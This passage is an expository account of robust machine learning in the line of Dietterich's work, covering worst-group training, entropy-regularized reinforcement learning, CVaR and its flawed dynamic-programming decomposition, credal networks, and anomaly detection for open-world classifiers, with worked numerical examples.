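Equal sampling achieved most of the improvement on the two image datasets, so the adversary was essential only for the language task. Worst-group training greatly improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

That is a good trade if the groups cover the conditions the network will meet. The method requires a group label for every training example, and it prepares the network for any new mixture of the groups. It does not protect against errors on a waterbird photographed on snow, because no group contains snow. Even for the listed groups, the training objective controls only the training loss. In the strongly penalized Waterbirds network, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 in the largest.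 Sagawa and colleagues partly corrected this by adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant, which raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent.

The same formula could apply to the preference training of language models, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model to favour the preferred ones. If nine in ten raters share the same taste, a model can suit them, fit the tenth badly and still have a low average loss. Training for the group with the highest loss would correct this, provided that developers record which group each rater belongs to. But careless raters are inconsistent, so their loss stays high whatever the model does, and the training might concentrate on fitting their mistakes. Hu and colleagues found this sensitivity to outliers with single examples, and here it would involve whole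 groups.

### Random behaviour as a defence

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. A common form of regularization here adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this bonus protects against an adversary who changes the rewards.

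One of their examples is a machine with two levers, which pay 2 and 1. A program that maximizes its expected reward always pulls the first. Suppose that an adversary may replace the payoffs $r_1$ and $r_2$ with $\tilde r_1$ and $\tilde r_2$, as long as

$$\log\left(e^{r_1 - \tilde r_1} + e^{r_2 - \tilde r_2}\right) \le \varepsilon.$$

Under this rule, the adversary can lower one payoff further by raising the other. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$, it can cut the first lever's payoff almost to 1 by greatly raising the second's, which doesn't help a program that never pulls the second lever. Against a program that pulls the first lever 73 percent of the time and the second 27 percent, the worst the adversary can do is make both levers pay 1.31, so the program averages at least 1.31. As in the workshop, the program does best against an adversary with a limited budget by spreading its choices,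 and training with the entropy bonus produces exactly this 73 to 27 split.

An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves that for any set of possible rewards, some reward function makes entropy-regularized training return a robust policy. The result has limited practical use because finding that reward function requires solving the robust problem first.

Protection is harder to prove when the adversary changes the effects of actions instead of the rewards. Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound for this case, and it requires training on a more pessimistic reward that can be difficult to calculate. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) obtained an exact equivalence by adding a second penalty, which depends on how much future reward the program expects from each state.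 This dependence makes sense because an action that leads to the wrong state does more harm if that state is a bad one.

The penalties mainly save computing time, because they replace a search for the worst case at every step. However, as Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) explain in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, fast methods of this kind generally assume that the adversary chooses the errors in each state independently. With no budget shared across states, the adversary can choose the worst errors in all of them at once, which brings back some of the pessimism that Dietterich's budget was meant to remove.

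Eysenbach and Levine also tested the limits of this protection. They trained a simulated robot to put a peg into a hole, with and without the entropy bonus, then used a search algorithm to find the most damaging place to move the hole. Both policies succeeded almost every time when the hole moved only a little. When it moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the policy trained with the bonus still worked, apparently because it had learned many routes to the hole while the other always took the same one. Beyond 2 centimetres, both failed. In a separate test with altered masses, training with the entropy bonus did at least as well as two methods designed around an explicit adversary, but only when the bonus was large.

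The peg result is good evidence that the bonus helps, but the 2-centimetre limit came from the experiment, not the theorem. The theorem defines the adversary's budget in terms of the policy's randomness, so an engineer who wants to know how far a real hole can move still has to test it.

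## Risk-sensitive objectives and robust inference

The entropy bonus makes a policy more varied, but the program still aims at a high average reward. Dietterich's third idea is to replace the average with a measure of how bad the bad outcomes are. He explains it with a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of acting step by step. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, such as the number of birds left on an island. The program's policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, the world moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the program receives a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$. The return of the policy is the total reward over $T$ steps:

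$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, \pi(s_t)).$$

Transitions in an MDP are random, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs. Most work on MDPs looks for the policy with the highest average return. Dietterich points out that a conservation plan could have a good average even though the species dies out in a quarter of the runs. People investing for retirement also have reason to care more about the bad runs than about the average.

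Dietterich recommends a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. In his illustration, most runs of the first policy earn high returns, but a long tail earns little, and the worst tenth average 3.06. The policy that maximizes CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ raises that average to 3.94. It also gives up a good deal of the highest returns, though he does not say how far the overall average falls.

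### Ten outcomes and an adversary

Suppose two policies each have ten equally likely returns. Policy A returns 0 once, 2 once and 10 eight times, so its mean is 8.2. Policy B returns 5 twice and 7 eight times, so its mean is 6.6. At $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR is the average of the two worst returns, which is 1 for A and 5 for B. A program that maximizes the mean chooses A, and one that maximizes CVaR chooses B.

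An adversary produces the same numbers. Let it multiply the probability of any return by at most 5, provided that the probabilities still add up to 1. Against A, it raises the probabilities of 0 and 2 from 0.1 to 0.5 each. That leaves nothing for the tens, and A's mean falls to $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Against B, it does the same to the two fives, and the mean falls to 5. In general, for returns $v_i$ with probabilities $p_i$,

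$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(V) = \min_{\xi} \sum_i p_i\, \xi_i\, v_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi_i \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\quad \sum_i p_i\, \xi_i = 1.$$

Mathematicians call this the dual form of CVaR. The multipliers $\xi_i$ are the adversary's choices, and $1/\alpha$ is its perturbation budget. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the adversary stronger:

| $\alpha$ | Largest multiplier | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
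|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The two policies tie at an $\alpha$ of about 0.47. Designers have to choose whether to set $\alpha$ above or below that value, just as they had to choose the budget in the workshop problem.

A smaller $\alpha$ is not always the safer choice, as the conservation example shows. Suppose a new plan cuts the risk of extinction from 25 to 15 percent, and a run returns 0 if it ends in extinction and 10 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst tenth of runs all end in extinction under both plans, so both have a CVaR of 0, which does not reflect the improvement. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the old plan has a CVaR of 1.7 and the new one 5.

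Value at risk, an older measure, is the highest return within the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For policy A at $\alpha = 0.2$, it is 2. If A's worst return were −100 instead of 0, value at risk would still be 2, but CVaR would fall from 1 to −49.

### One budget for the whole trajectory

An outcome in an MDP is a trajectory, the sequence of states from start to finish, and its probability is the product of its transition probabilities. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, gave an adversary the power to multiply each transition probability by a factor $\delta_t$. The changed probabilities must still add up to 1, and the product of the factors along any trajectory may not exceed a budget $\eta$. They proved that the worst average return this adversary can cause is the policy's CVaR at $\alpha = 1/\eta$:

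$$\min_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T} \mathbb{E}_{\delta}[V] = \text{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(V).$$

In the proof, the factors along a trajectory multiply into one factor for the whole trajectory, which lies between 0 and $\eta$. The adversary in the dual form chooses those factors.

Because the budget covers the whole trajectory, the adversary is much weaker than one that gets a fresh budget at every step. If a machine has a 10 percent chance of a fault at each of two steps, both faults occur in 1 percent of runs. An adversary with a total budget of 5 can raise that to 5 percent. With a fresh budget of 5 at each step, it can raise the chance of each fault to 50 percent, so both occur in 25 percent of runs. The fast methods that Derman and colleagues described generally assume the stronger adversary.

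The theorem needs a small correction. Chow and colleagues let each factor depend only on the current state and the next one, but the worst adversary may need to know more of the history. Suppose two fair coin tosses each pay 1 for heads, with a step between them in which nothing happens, so that the state at the second toss does not record the first result. At $\alpha = 0.75$, CVaR is 2/3, because the worst three of the four equally likely outcomes pay 0, 1 and 1 in total. To push the average that low, the adversary must rule out two heads but still allow either toss alone to come up heads, so it has to know the first result when it changes the odds of the second toss. Otherwise it can push the average no lower than 5/6. The equality holds if the factors may depend on the whole history.

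Dietterich concluded from the theorem that "Acting conservatively confers robustness!" A designer who chooses policy B out of concern about bad luck also gains protection against a faulty model, without having to list the faults in advance. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the average return stays at or above the CVaR the designer calculated as long as no trajectory is more than five times as likely as in the model.

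That condition is harder to meet in long tasks, because small errors compound while the budget that keeps this adversary mild applies to the whole trajectory. If the model understates each probability along a trajectory by a factor of 1.1, the error after 20 steps is a factor of 6.7, which exceeds a budget of 5 and so falls outside the protection.

Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated vehicle that crosses a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move has a cost of 1, a collision has a cost of 40 and ends the run, and 5 percent of moves go in a random direction. They computed one policy for the lowest average cost and another for CVaR at $\alpha = 0.11$, both on the correct map. Then they made 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle had a 50 percent chance of shifting to a neighbouring cell, and ran each policy 20 times on every map. The average-cost policy failed in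 more than 120 of its 400 runs, and the CVaR policy failed in 5. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was 18.878, about 4 percent higher than the other policy's 18.137. All the maps were variants of a single layout, and the size of the benefit must depend on how close the shortest route passes to the obstacles.

### The mistake in the algorithm

The usual way to solve an MDP is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in each state. This works for the average return because the best action does not depend on how the program reached the state. With CVaR, the best action can depend on what happened earlier, since earlier gains and losses affect whether a run ends up among the worst.

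Chow and colleagues dealt with this by adding a running risk level to the state. At each step, the adversary divides its weight among the possible next states, and each state's share determines the risk level there. Pflug and Pichler had already proved that this calculation gives the exact CVaR for a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues extended it by choosing the best action separately for each combination of state and risk level. They claimed that this gives the optimal policy and that a single computation covers every value of $\alpha$.

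Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, refuted the claim with a counterexample. A program starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the second state it receives a reward of 10. In the first it can take a safe action that returns 0, or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.5$, CVaR is the average return over the worst half of the runs. With the safe action, those runs all return 0, so CVaR is 0. With the gamble, 20 percent of all runs return −50 and the other 30 percent in the worst half return 10, so CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the dynamic program gives 4.

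The dynamic program gets the order of moves wrong. In the real problem, the designers commit to a policy, and the adversary then chooses the weight $w$ to put on the first state. Against the safe action it chooses $w = 1$, and against the gamble $w = 0.4$. In the dynamic program, the adversary chooses $w$ first, and the program responds with whichever action is better for that weight. The adversary's best choice is then $w = 0.6$, where both actions give an average of 4. If $\theta_\pi(w)$ is the average for policy $\pi$ and weight $w$,

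$$\max_\pi \min_w \theta_\pi(w) = 0 \;<\; 4 = \min_w \max_\pi \theta_\pi(w).$$

Hau and colleagues built a second example to show that the inflated estimate can also lead to the wrong policy. The best policy in this example has a CVaR of 50, but the dynamic program gives an estimate of 100 and selects actions whose true CVaR is 0. They showed that this loss can be arbitrarily large and that using a finer grid of risk levels does not remove it. Several later algorithms had relied on the same step, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

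The correction does not affect the link between CVaR and robustness. The theorem behind that link gives the value of CVaR for a given policy, and the error was in the search for the best policy. Dietterich relied only on the link, so his conclusion still stands. The grid results also stand because they are counts of what happened, though the vehicle's cautious policy may not have been the best one available.

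Designers can still find the best policy with an older method, which Hau and colleagues confirm is sound. It uses another formula for CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(V) = \max_z \Big( z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - V,\, 0)\big] \Big).$$

For policy A at $\alpha = 0.2$, the best $z$ is 2. The expected shortfall below 2 is 0.2, and $2 - 5 \times 0.2 = 1$, as before. To optimize, the designers fix a value of $z$, find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below it, and repeat for other values. The program has to track the accumulated reward, which has no natural limits. The faulty method was attractive because it tracks a risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1.

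Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, showed that part of the original ambition was impossible. In a small MDP from Hau and colleagues, they tracked the running risk level under the best policy for each of three starting risk levels, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All three policies reach the same state with a running risk level of 0.5, but each must take a different action there. No policy that uses only the state and the running risk level can therefore be optimal for all three starting levels. Godbout and Durand advise designers to choose the risk level $\alpha$ first and train a policy for it.

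### Where people use CVaR

CVaR is well established in finance, and Hau and colleagues describe it as a gold standard in banking regulation. They list research that applies risk-averse methods to autonomous driving, drones, the timing of liver transplants, HIV treatment and the sale of large investments. The list shows wide interest, but not how much CVaR improves the results of large learned systems. Godbout and Durand present the findings of their theoretical 2025 paper as groundwork for better algorithms.

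One practical obstacle is that the tail contains few examples. A program that learns by trial and error with $\alpha = 0.01$ gets its information about the tail from about one run in 100, so it needs far more runs than a program that learns from the average.

Developers could in principle use the same objective to train a language model. They would sample many answers to a prompt, score each one, and train the model to improve the worst few. If 99 answers score 1 and one dangerous answer scores −10, the mean is 0.89, but CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is −10. However, the scores usually come from another learned model, and the lowest-scoring answers may include good ones that it scored wrongly. Training on them would then concentrate on the scoring model's errors, much as worst-group training might concentrate on careless raters.

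### Robust inference

Dietterich's fourth idea is to draw conclusions in a way that accounts for uncertainty in the probabilities themselves. One approach, hierarchical Bayesian modelling, gives each uncertain probability its own distribution. The X-ray program from the earlier example assumed that 30 percent of its patients had influenza. A hierarchical version would treat that figure as unknown and assign probabilities to a range of values around it. Exact calculation is rarely feasible, so programs draw random samples from the model. They can then apply CVaR to the samples, which connects this idea to the third.

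Credal networks avoid the second layer of probabilities. An ordinary Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each one, and a credal network allows a convex set of distributions, such as a range for each probability. Suppose that the share of influenza among the X-ray patients lies somewhere between 20 and 40 percent. Applying Bayes' rule at the two ends gives

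$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.01}{0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.001} \approx 0.71 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.4 \times 0.01}{0.4 \times 0.01 + 0.6 \times 0.001} \approx 0.87.$$

The original program gave a single probability of 81 percent. A doctor who treats for influenza only above 80 percent would start treatment based on that figure, but the range of 71 to 87 percent shows that the evidence does not settle whether to treat. The drawback, Dietterich notes, is that exact inference in credal networks is generally intractable, though Antonucci and Zaffalon found an efficient algorithm for restricted types.

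Adnan Darwiche and his colleagues approached robustness through the choice of medical tests. Their same-decision probability is the probability that a decision would stay the same after further evidence. Suppose the doctor treats whichever disease is more likely, and one more test is available that is positive in 90 percent of influenza cases and 20 percent of bacterial ones. A positive result would raise the probability of influenza from 81 to 95 percent, and a negative result would lower it to 35 percent and change the diagnosis. The same-decision probability is therefore the probability of a positive result, which is 77 percent.

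A common rule is to choose the test with the highest expected value of information. Darwiche's group instead chooses the test most likely to lead to a diagnosis that later tests will not change. This criterion suits a doctor who wants to know when to stop testing.

Neither method appears to have become a standard tool in machine learning. Both work best on models with a modest number of named variables, such as diseases and symptoms, and the field has moved towards large neural networks that have no such variables. Dietterich's keynote slides cover both methods only briefly, on one shared slide headed "Many Other Examples".

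### Harms the model leaves out

In the dual form of CVaR, an adversary multiplies the probabilities of events, so it can affect only events with nonzero probability, as Godbout and Durand mention. This is the basis of a serious objection to using CVaR for safety, since a tail that designers calculate from a model cannot contain harms that the model omits.

Suppose an unmodelled flaw in policy B turns one of its eight returns of 7 into −50. The model still gives B a CVaR of 5 at $\alpha = 0.2$, so the designers would choose it as the safer policy, but its true CVaR is $(-50 + 5)/2 = -22.5$, far worse than A's 1. A smaller $\alpha$ does not help, because even the strongest adversary can only force the worst return in the model, which is 5.

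Robust inference has the same weakness. The X-ray patient in the earlier example had COVID, but every distribution in the credal network gives COVID a probability of 0. The range of 71 to 87 percent is for a different disease, so it misses the correct diagnosis just as a single figure would, even though it looks more cautious.

The objection is consistent with Dietterich's position, since he lists both ideas as defences against known unknowns, but it limits what a designer can infer from his slogan. Adding the missing event to the model helps only if its probability is roughly right. If the model gives a flood a probability of 0.1 percent and the true probability is 2 percent, the model is wrong by a factor of 20, and the designer would need an $\alpha$ of 0.05 or less to allow for the error.

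Caution can still protect by accident against harms that the model omits. In the grid test, the original map treated the cells next to an obstacle as free of collisions, so the theorem did not cover an obstacle that moved into one of them. The CVaR policy still did well because it kept its distance from the mapped obstacles, and the new hazards were right beside them. Keeping that distance would not have protected the vehicle from a hazard in open ground, and the longer route might even have led the vehicle into it.

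## Anomaly detection as a guard in front of a classifier

Dietterich's fifth idea, detecting model failures, is the first of his four ideas for dealing with unknown unknowns. He argued for it with the example of his group's stream-insect classifier, which passed its tests but could not be deployed.

### A classifier with no place for a twig

Every year the United States Environmental Protection Agency runs a randomized survey of freshwater insects. Field workers collect specimens, and a laboratory identifies the stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies to at least the genus level, because scientists can infer from the mix of species which pollutants have been in the water. To automate the identification, entomologists gathered 100 specimens from each of 54 groups of insects, and Dietterich's team trained a classifier on photographs of them. The classifier was right about 90 percent of the time.

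The trouble with leaves and twigs came from the training method. Discriminative training learns only the boundaries between categories, so the classifier has to assign every image, even a photograph of a twig, to one of its 54 categories. Generative training, the main alternative, learns what the images in each category look like, so it could in principle give a twig a low probability under all 54. The group used discriminative training because it usually produces more accurate classifiers.

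The classifier can abstain when its confidence is low, but this catches a novel item, such as a twig, only if the item falls near a boundary between classes. Some novel items did. When the group set the cut-off so that false alarms (familiar inputs rejected as novel) and missed alarms (novel inputs accepted as familiar) occurred at equal rates, both rates were above 20 percent. Even at 20 percent, if a net held 500 insects from the 54 groups and 500 other items, the classifier would accept 400 of the insects and 100 of the other items. A fifth of the entries in the survey would then be wrong, even if the classifier never mistook one species for another.

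Low confidence is a poor sign of novelty because confidence measures how clearly an input belongs to one category rather than another. Suppose a classifier separates two insect species by length alone, with the boundary at 10 millimetres, and its confidence in the longer species is $1/(1+e^{-(\ell-10)})$ for a length of $\ell$ millimetres. That confidence is 88 percent for an insect of 12 millimetres and almost 100 percent for a twig of 60 millimetres.

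### The guard and the isolation forest

Dietterich's group therefore put a separate detector in front of the classifier. The detector computes an anomaly score $A(x)$ for each input $x$. The system rejects the input if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise, the classifier labels it.

They mostly used an isolation forest as the detector, which measures how quickly random cuts separate an input from the rest of the data. To grow one tree, a program picks a measurement at random, picks a random value between the smallest and largest in the data, and splits the examples there. It splits each part again in the same way until every example is alone. Suppose that nine insects range from 8 to 12 millimetres in length and a twig among them is 60 millimetres long. The first cut on length has a 92 percent chance of falling between 12 and 60, which isolates the twig, while separating the insects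 from one another takes several more cuts.

Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, gives the formula for the score:

$$A(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}.$$

Here $\bar h(x)$ is the number of cuts that $x$ passes on its way to a leaf, averaged over all the trees, and $c(n)$ is the expected depth of a leaf in a random tree with $n$ leaves. For 256 examples, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. An input that averages 4 cuts scores 0.76, one that averages 10.2 scores 0.5, and one that averages 14 scores 0.39.

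A guard builds its trees from familiar examples only, then passes each new input through them. Every cut lies within the range of the familiar data, so if the longest familiar insect measures 12 millimetres, a 60-millimetre twig gets the same score as a 13-millimetre twig that matches it in every other measurement. The forest's score responds to sparse regions and edges of the data, but not to how far beyond the edge an input lies.

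Dietterich reported a test on a public dataset of printed letters. His group trained a forest on examples of A and B, then tested it on all 26 letters. The forest did better than a rejection rule based on the classifier's own confidence, but to miss fewer than 5 percent of the novel letters, it had to reject 50 percent of the As and Bs. He concluded that there was "a lot of room for improvement".

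### Waiting for a batch

Novelty is easier to detect in a group of inputs than in a single one. Change-point detection assumes that inputs come from the training distribution for a while and then from a different one. A standard method uses a statistical test to decide whether the $k$ most recent inputs and the $k$ before them could have come from the same distribution.

A weak guard can become a strong one if its alarms are counted over a batch of items. Suppose it raises an alarm for 20 percent of familiar items and 80 percent of novel ones. A single alarm is little evidence that an item is novel. But a batch of 100 familiar items sets off about 20 alarms and very rarely more than 30, while a batch of 100 that includes 30 novel items sets off about 38.

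This causes a delay of about $k$ inputs, during which the system keeps making mistakes. The delay is acceptable in a survey, where the laboratory can recheck a batch of photographs, but not in a car that has just encountered an unfamiliar vehicle.

A system that detects a change may be able to adapt to it if no new categories are involved. If only the mix of inputs has changed, as when a survey moves to a river with more mayflies that look the same as before, covariate shift methods can correct for it. These methods assume that the right answer for any given input has stayed the same. Domain adaptation methods drop that assumption and look for features that the old and new settings share.

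### Which detector works best

Dietterich's grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for work on two preliminary questions: which detector to use, and whether an existing method could already do the job. *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds* (Fern, Dietterich and colleagues, 2017) describes the comparison of detectors, which Andrew Emmott led. His team built 25,685 test problems from 15 public data sets by treating some categories as normal and the rest as anomalies. The problems differed in how deeply the anomalies lay among the normal points, how rare they were, how tightly they clustered and how many irrelevant measurements the data included.

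The team ran eight detectors on these problems. The isolation forest did slightly better than the rest, and five others were about equal. The worst two were the one-class support vector machine and a close relative, which draw a boundary around most of the data. Kumar adds that the detectors needed only 500 to 2,000 examples to reach their best performance and got worse with more data, which the group had not yet explained.

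These data sets consist mostly of a modest number of measurements that somebody chose for a reason, and anomaly detection is most likely to work on data of this kind. Dietterich's later talk *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* describes a network of more than 500 automated weather stations in East and West Africa whose operators need to find broken sensors. A temperature of 38 degrees and a humidity of 95 percent may each be ordinary, but together they are suspicious. Because the pair alone does not show which instrument is at fault, the program also scores each sensor's recent history and its agreement with neighbouring stations, then works out which combination of broken and working sensors best explains all the scores.

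The existing method, conformal prediction, returns a set of plausible labels instead of one. The set can be empty when no label fits, which would be the right response to a novel item. Kumar reports that the method achieved its stated accuracy on familiar categories. But the more training data a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) had, the more confidently it assigned novel items to familiar categories. The group saw a similar effect in a neural network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object and tested on pictures from the computer game NetHack. Fern and colleagues also showed mushrooms to a network trained on cats, dogs, fictional animals and string beans. They concluded that conformal prediction could not reliably detect novel classes.

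That pattern is worrying because engineers usually try to fix a model's errors by adding data. Training on more pictures of cats and dogs helps a classifier separate the two more sharply, but it then also labels a mushroom as a cat or a dog with more confidence.

### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold $\tau$ reduces false alarms but increases missed alarms. Designers can control false alarms easily because they have familiar examples. To reject only 5 percent of these, they set $\tau$ at the score that 95 percent stay below. To control missed alarms in the same way, they would need the scores of novel items, but they have no labelled data for the unknown classes, which is why *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2021) calls them unknown.

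Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, solved this with a second, unlabeled sample, such as the unsorted contents of a net. Let $F_0(s)$, $F_m(s)$ and $F_a(s)$ be the fractions of familiar, unsorted and novel items that score $s$ or less, and let $\alpha$ be the share of novel items in the unsorted sample. Then $F_m = (1-\alpha)F_0 + \alpha F_a$, so
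$$F_a(s) = \frac{F_m(s) - (1-\alpha)F_0(s)}{\alpha}.$$
Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1, and that 60 percent of the familiar items and 54.5 percent of the unsorted ones score 0.4 or less. Then $F_a(0.4) = (0.545 - 0.54)/0.1 = 0.05$, so a threshold of 0.4 misses 5 percent of the novel items. Liu and colleagues proved that, with enough data, a threshold chosen this way achieves the desired detection rate with high probability. The designers must know $\alpha$ or an upper bound on it, and later novel items must come from the same distribution as those in the sample, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who invents new kinds of items.

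The guarantee limits missed anomalies but not false alarms. In the example, the same threshold rejects 40 percent of the familiar items. A detector that scores inputs at random could satisfy the guarantee by rejecting 95 percent of all inputs. With a target of 95 percent detection, Liu and colleagues measured false alarm rates between 3.6 and 26.9 percent on six public data sets, and higher rates on two sets of images.

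The method also needs a lot of data when novel items are rare, because dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies small errors. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in $F_m$ becomes ten points in $F_a$. For a margin of five points and 95 percent certainty, the theorem requires about 8,000 examples in each sample when half the items are novel, and about 315,000 when a tenth are. Liu and colleagues found these figures pessimistic. In one simulation, the target was to detect 98 percent of novel items. The method detected 97.5 percent on average with 10,000 examples in each sample and a tenth of the items novel, but 71 percent with 100 examples and a hundredth of the items novel.

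The share $\alpha$ is hard to know accurately. Overstating it preserves the guarantee, but when Liu and colleagues did so by one percentage point or less, the false alarm rate rose by as much as 33.6 points. Scientists who have sorted many nets by hand may have a good estimate, but Dietterich acknowledged in 2021 that the data alone cannot, in general, determine the share. If some novel insects get exactly the same anomaly scores as familiar ones, the unsorted sample looks the same as one with fewer novel insects. He described later work on estimating a value that is very likely to be below the true share. The guarantee needs an upper bound instead, but one of five estimators still came close to the desired detection rate on six data sets.

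### What to do after an alarm

In the insect survey, a scientist looks at each rejected photograph, so a false alarm adds a minute or two of work. Kumar quotes Dietterich on a harder case, a self-driving car that detects an anomaly. The car might slow down and pull over, but if the anomaly is a blanket of snow on an icy day, sudden braking could cause a collision. Dietterich thought that no action is safe in every situation, though removing energy from the system is usually a good idea. Fern and colleagues raised the same problem at the end of their slides, asking how to prove that the system and its safety action are safe in combination.

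False alarms limit the usefulness of an anomaly detector as a guard. If a car passes 1,000 familiar objects in an hour and its detector wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, the car would pull over 50 times. Engineers would raise the threshold for rejection until the car was usable, but the detector would then miss more novel objects.

### What deep networks did to the idea

The isolation forest suited data with a few meaningful measurements, but a photograph has thousands of pixels that mean little individually. The natural plan was to use a deep neural network to reduce each photograph to a shorter list of features and run the detector on those. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks (2015)* described detecting unknown objects with deep networks as an unsolved problem. It found that rejecting low-probability answers helped somewhat but did not stop the networks from accepting "fooling images", artificial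 pictures that a network classifies as an object with high confidence.

Garrepalli, a student at Oregon State, tested the plan on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Garrepalli trained the network on 80 of the categories and used the other 20 as novel ones, then measured the AUROC of several detectors. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random novel image as more anomalous than a random familiar one, and guessing gives 0.5.

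| Anomaly score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Isolation forest on the features | 0.51 |
| Local outlier factor on the features | 0.44 |
| Low probability for the likeliest category | 0.68 |
| Spread of probability over the categories | 0.68 |
| Small largest logit | 0.72 |

The isolation forest, the best detector in Emmott's comparison, did no better than guessing. Local outlier factor compares how far an input is from its nearest neighbours with how far those neighbours are from theirs. It did worse than guessing, tending to rank familiar images as more anomalous than unfamiliar ones.

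One likely reason is that a classifier discards information it does not need to tell its classes apart. Garrepalli's analysis implies that distinguishing 54 groups requires only six bits of information, so training need not preserve the features that would make a twig stand out. Dietterich showed the effect in 2024 in a network trained on six kinds of object. Training had pulled the familiar images outward into clusters, while most of the novel images stayed near the middle, where a method that looks for outliers will not find them.

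The best score in the table was the classifier's own largest logit. A logit is the number the network gives a category before converting the numbers into probabilities. Logits of 10, 2 and 2 produce the same probabilities as logits of 3, −5 and −5, because only the differences matter. But the first set contains much stronger evidence for its leading category, and the largest logit preserves that information.

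An AUROC is hard to compare with the error rates of the insect rule. But if the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow bell curves of the same width, each AUROC corresponds to definite error rates:

| AUROC | Equal error rate | False alarms when the guard misses 5% of novel inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 49% | 95% |
| 0.72 | 34% | 79% |
| 0.80 | 28% | 68% |
| 0.91 | 17% | 40% |

On the same assumption, the insect rule and the letter test both correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88. An AUROC of 0.72 is therefore much worse than the result Dietterich had called unacceptable, although the photographs and categories are different and perhaps harder.

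### Better classifiers and missing features

In 2022, Sagar Vaze and three colleagues proposed a simpler method. As Dietterich describes it, they carefully trained an ordinary classifier, using recent refinements such as randomly altered copies of the training images, and then used the largest logit as the anomaly score. This competed well with methods designed for anomaly detection. Networks that were better at distinguishing the familiar categories were also better at detecting novel ones.

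To explain why the largest logit works, Dietterich and his co-author Guyer proposed in 2022 that networks respond to the absence of familiar features rather than to novelty itself. A network trained without elephants has no feature for a trunk or tusks, but it gives an elephant low logits because the elephant's head fails to activate the features it has learned for other animals' heads. To test this, they blurred the objects in photographs to identify the features that depended on the object rather than the background. They found that a drop in the features that normally count in favour of a category explained most of the change in the largest logit. Their explanation predicts that a familiar animal half hidden behind a tree will set off a false alarm, and that an elephant with wings will pass as an ordinary elephant to a network trained on elephants, because the wings don't lower the largest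 logit.

Dietterich put the AUROC of the largest logit at between 0.73 and 0.91 in the tests he reviewed in 2024. Even on the easiest test, an AUROC of 0.91 means an equal error rate of about 17 percent by the conversion above. That is a small improvement on the insect rule's 20 percent after more than a decade of work. He concluded that existing methods of novelty detection "perform poorly with deep learning".

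Garrepalli tested whether the features or the scores caused the problem by training a detector on labelled examples of the novel categories. Nobody could do this in practice, but it gives an idea of how much information the features contain. On CIFAR-100 this detector reached 0.80, and the largest logit reached 0.72. Retraining the whole network on all 100 categories raised the figure only to 0.82.

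In a second experiment, Garrepalli used CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories, and trained a network both to classify images and to reconstruct them, so that it would discard less information. The detector with labelled examples then reached 0.98, but the largest logit reached only 0.79. The features contained nearly all the information needed to recognize the novel objects, but it was hard to extract without knowing what to look for.

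### Practising on outliers

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Dietterich proposed giving the network some practice. Their method, outlier exposure, adds a second collection of images that belong to none of the categories, and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the categories when it sees one. In symbols, with familiar examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and outliers $u_j$,

$$\min_h \sum_i L(h(x_i), y_i) - \lambda \sum_j H(h(u_j)),$$

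where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second goal. An ideal insect classifier would respond to a leaf by giving each of its 54 groups a probability just under 2 percent.

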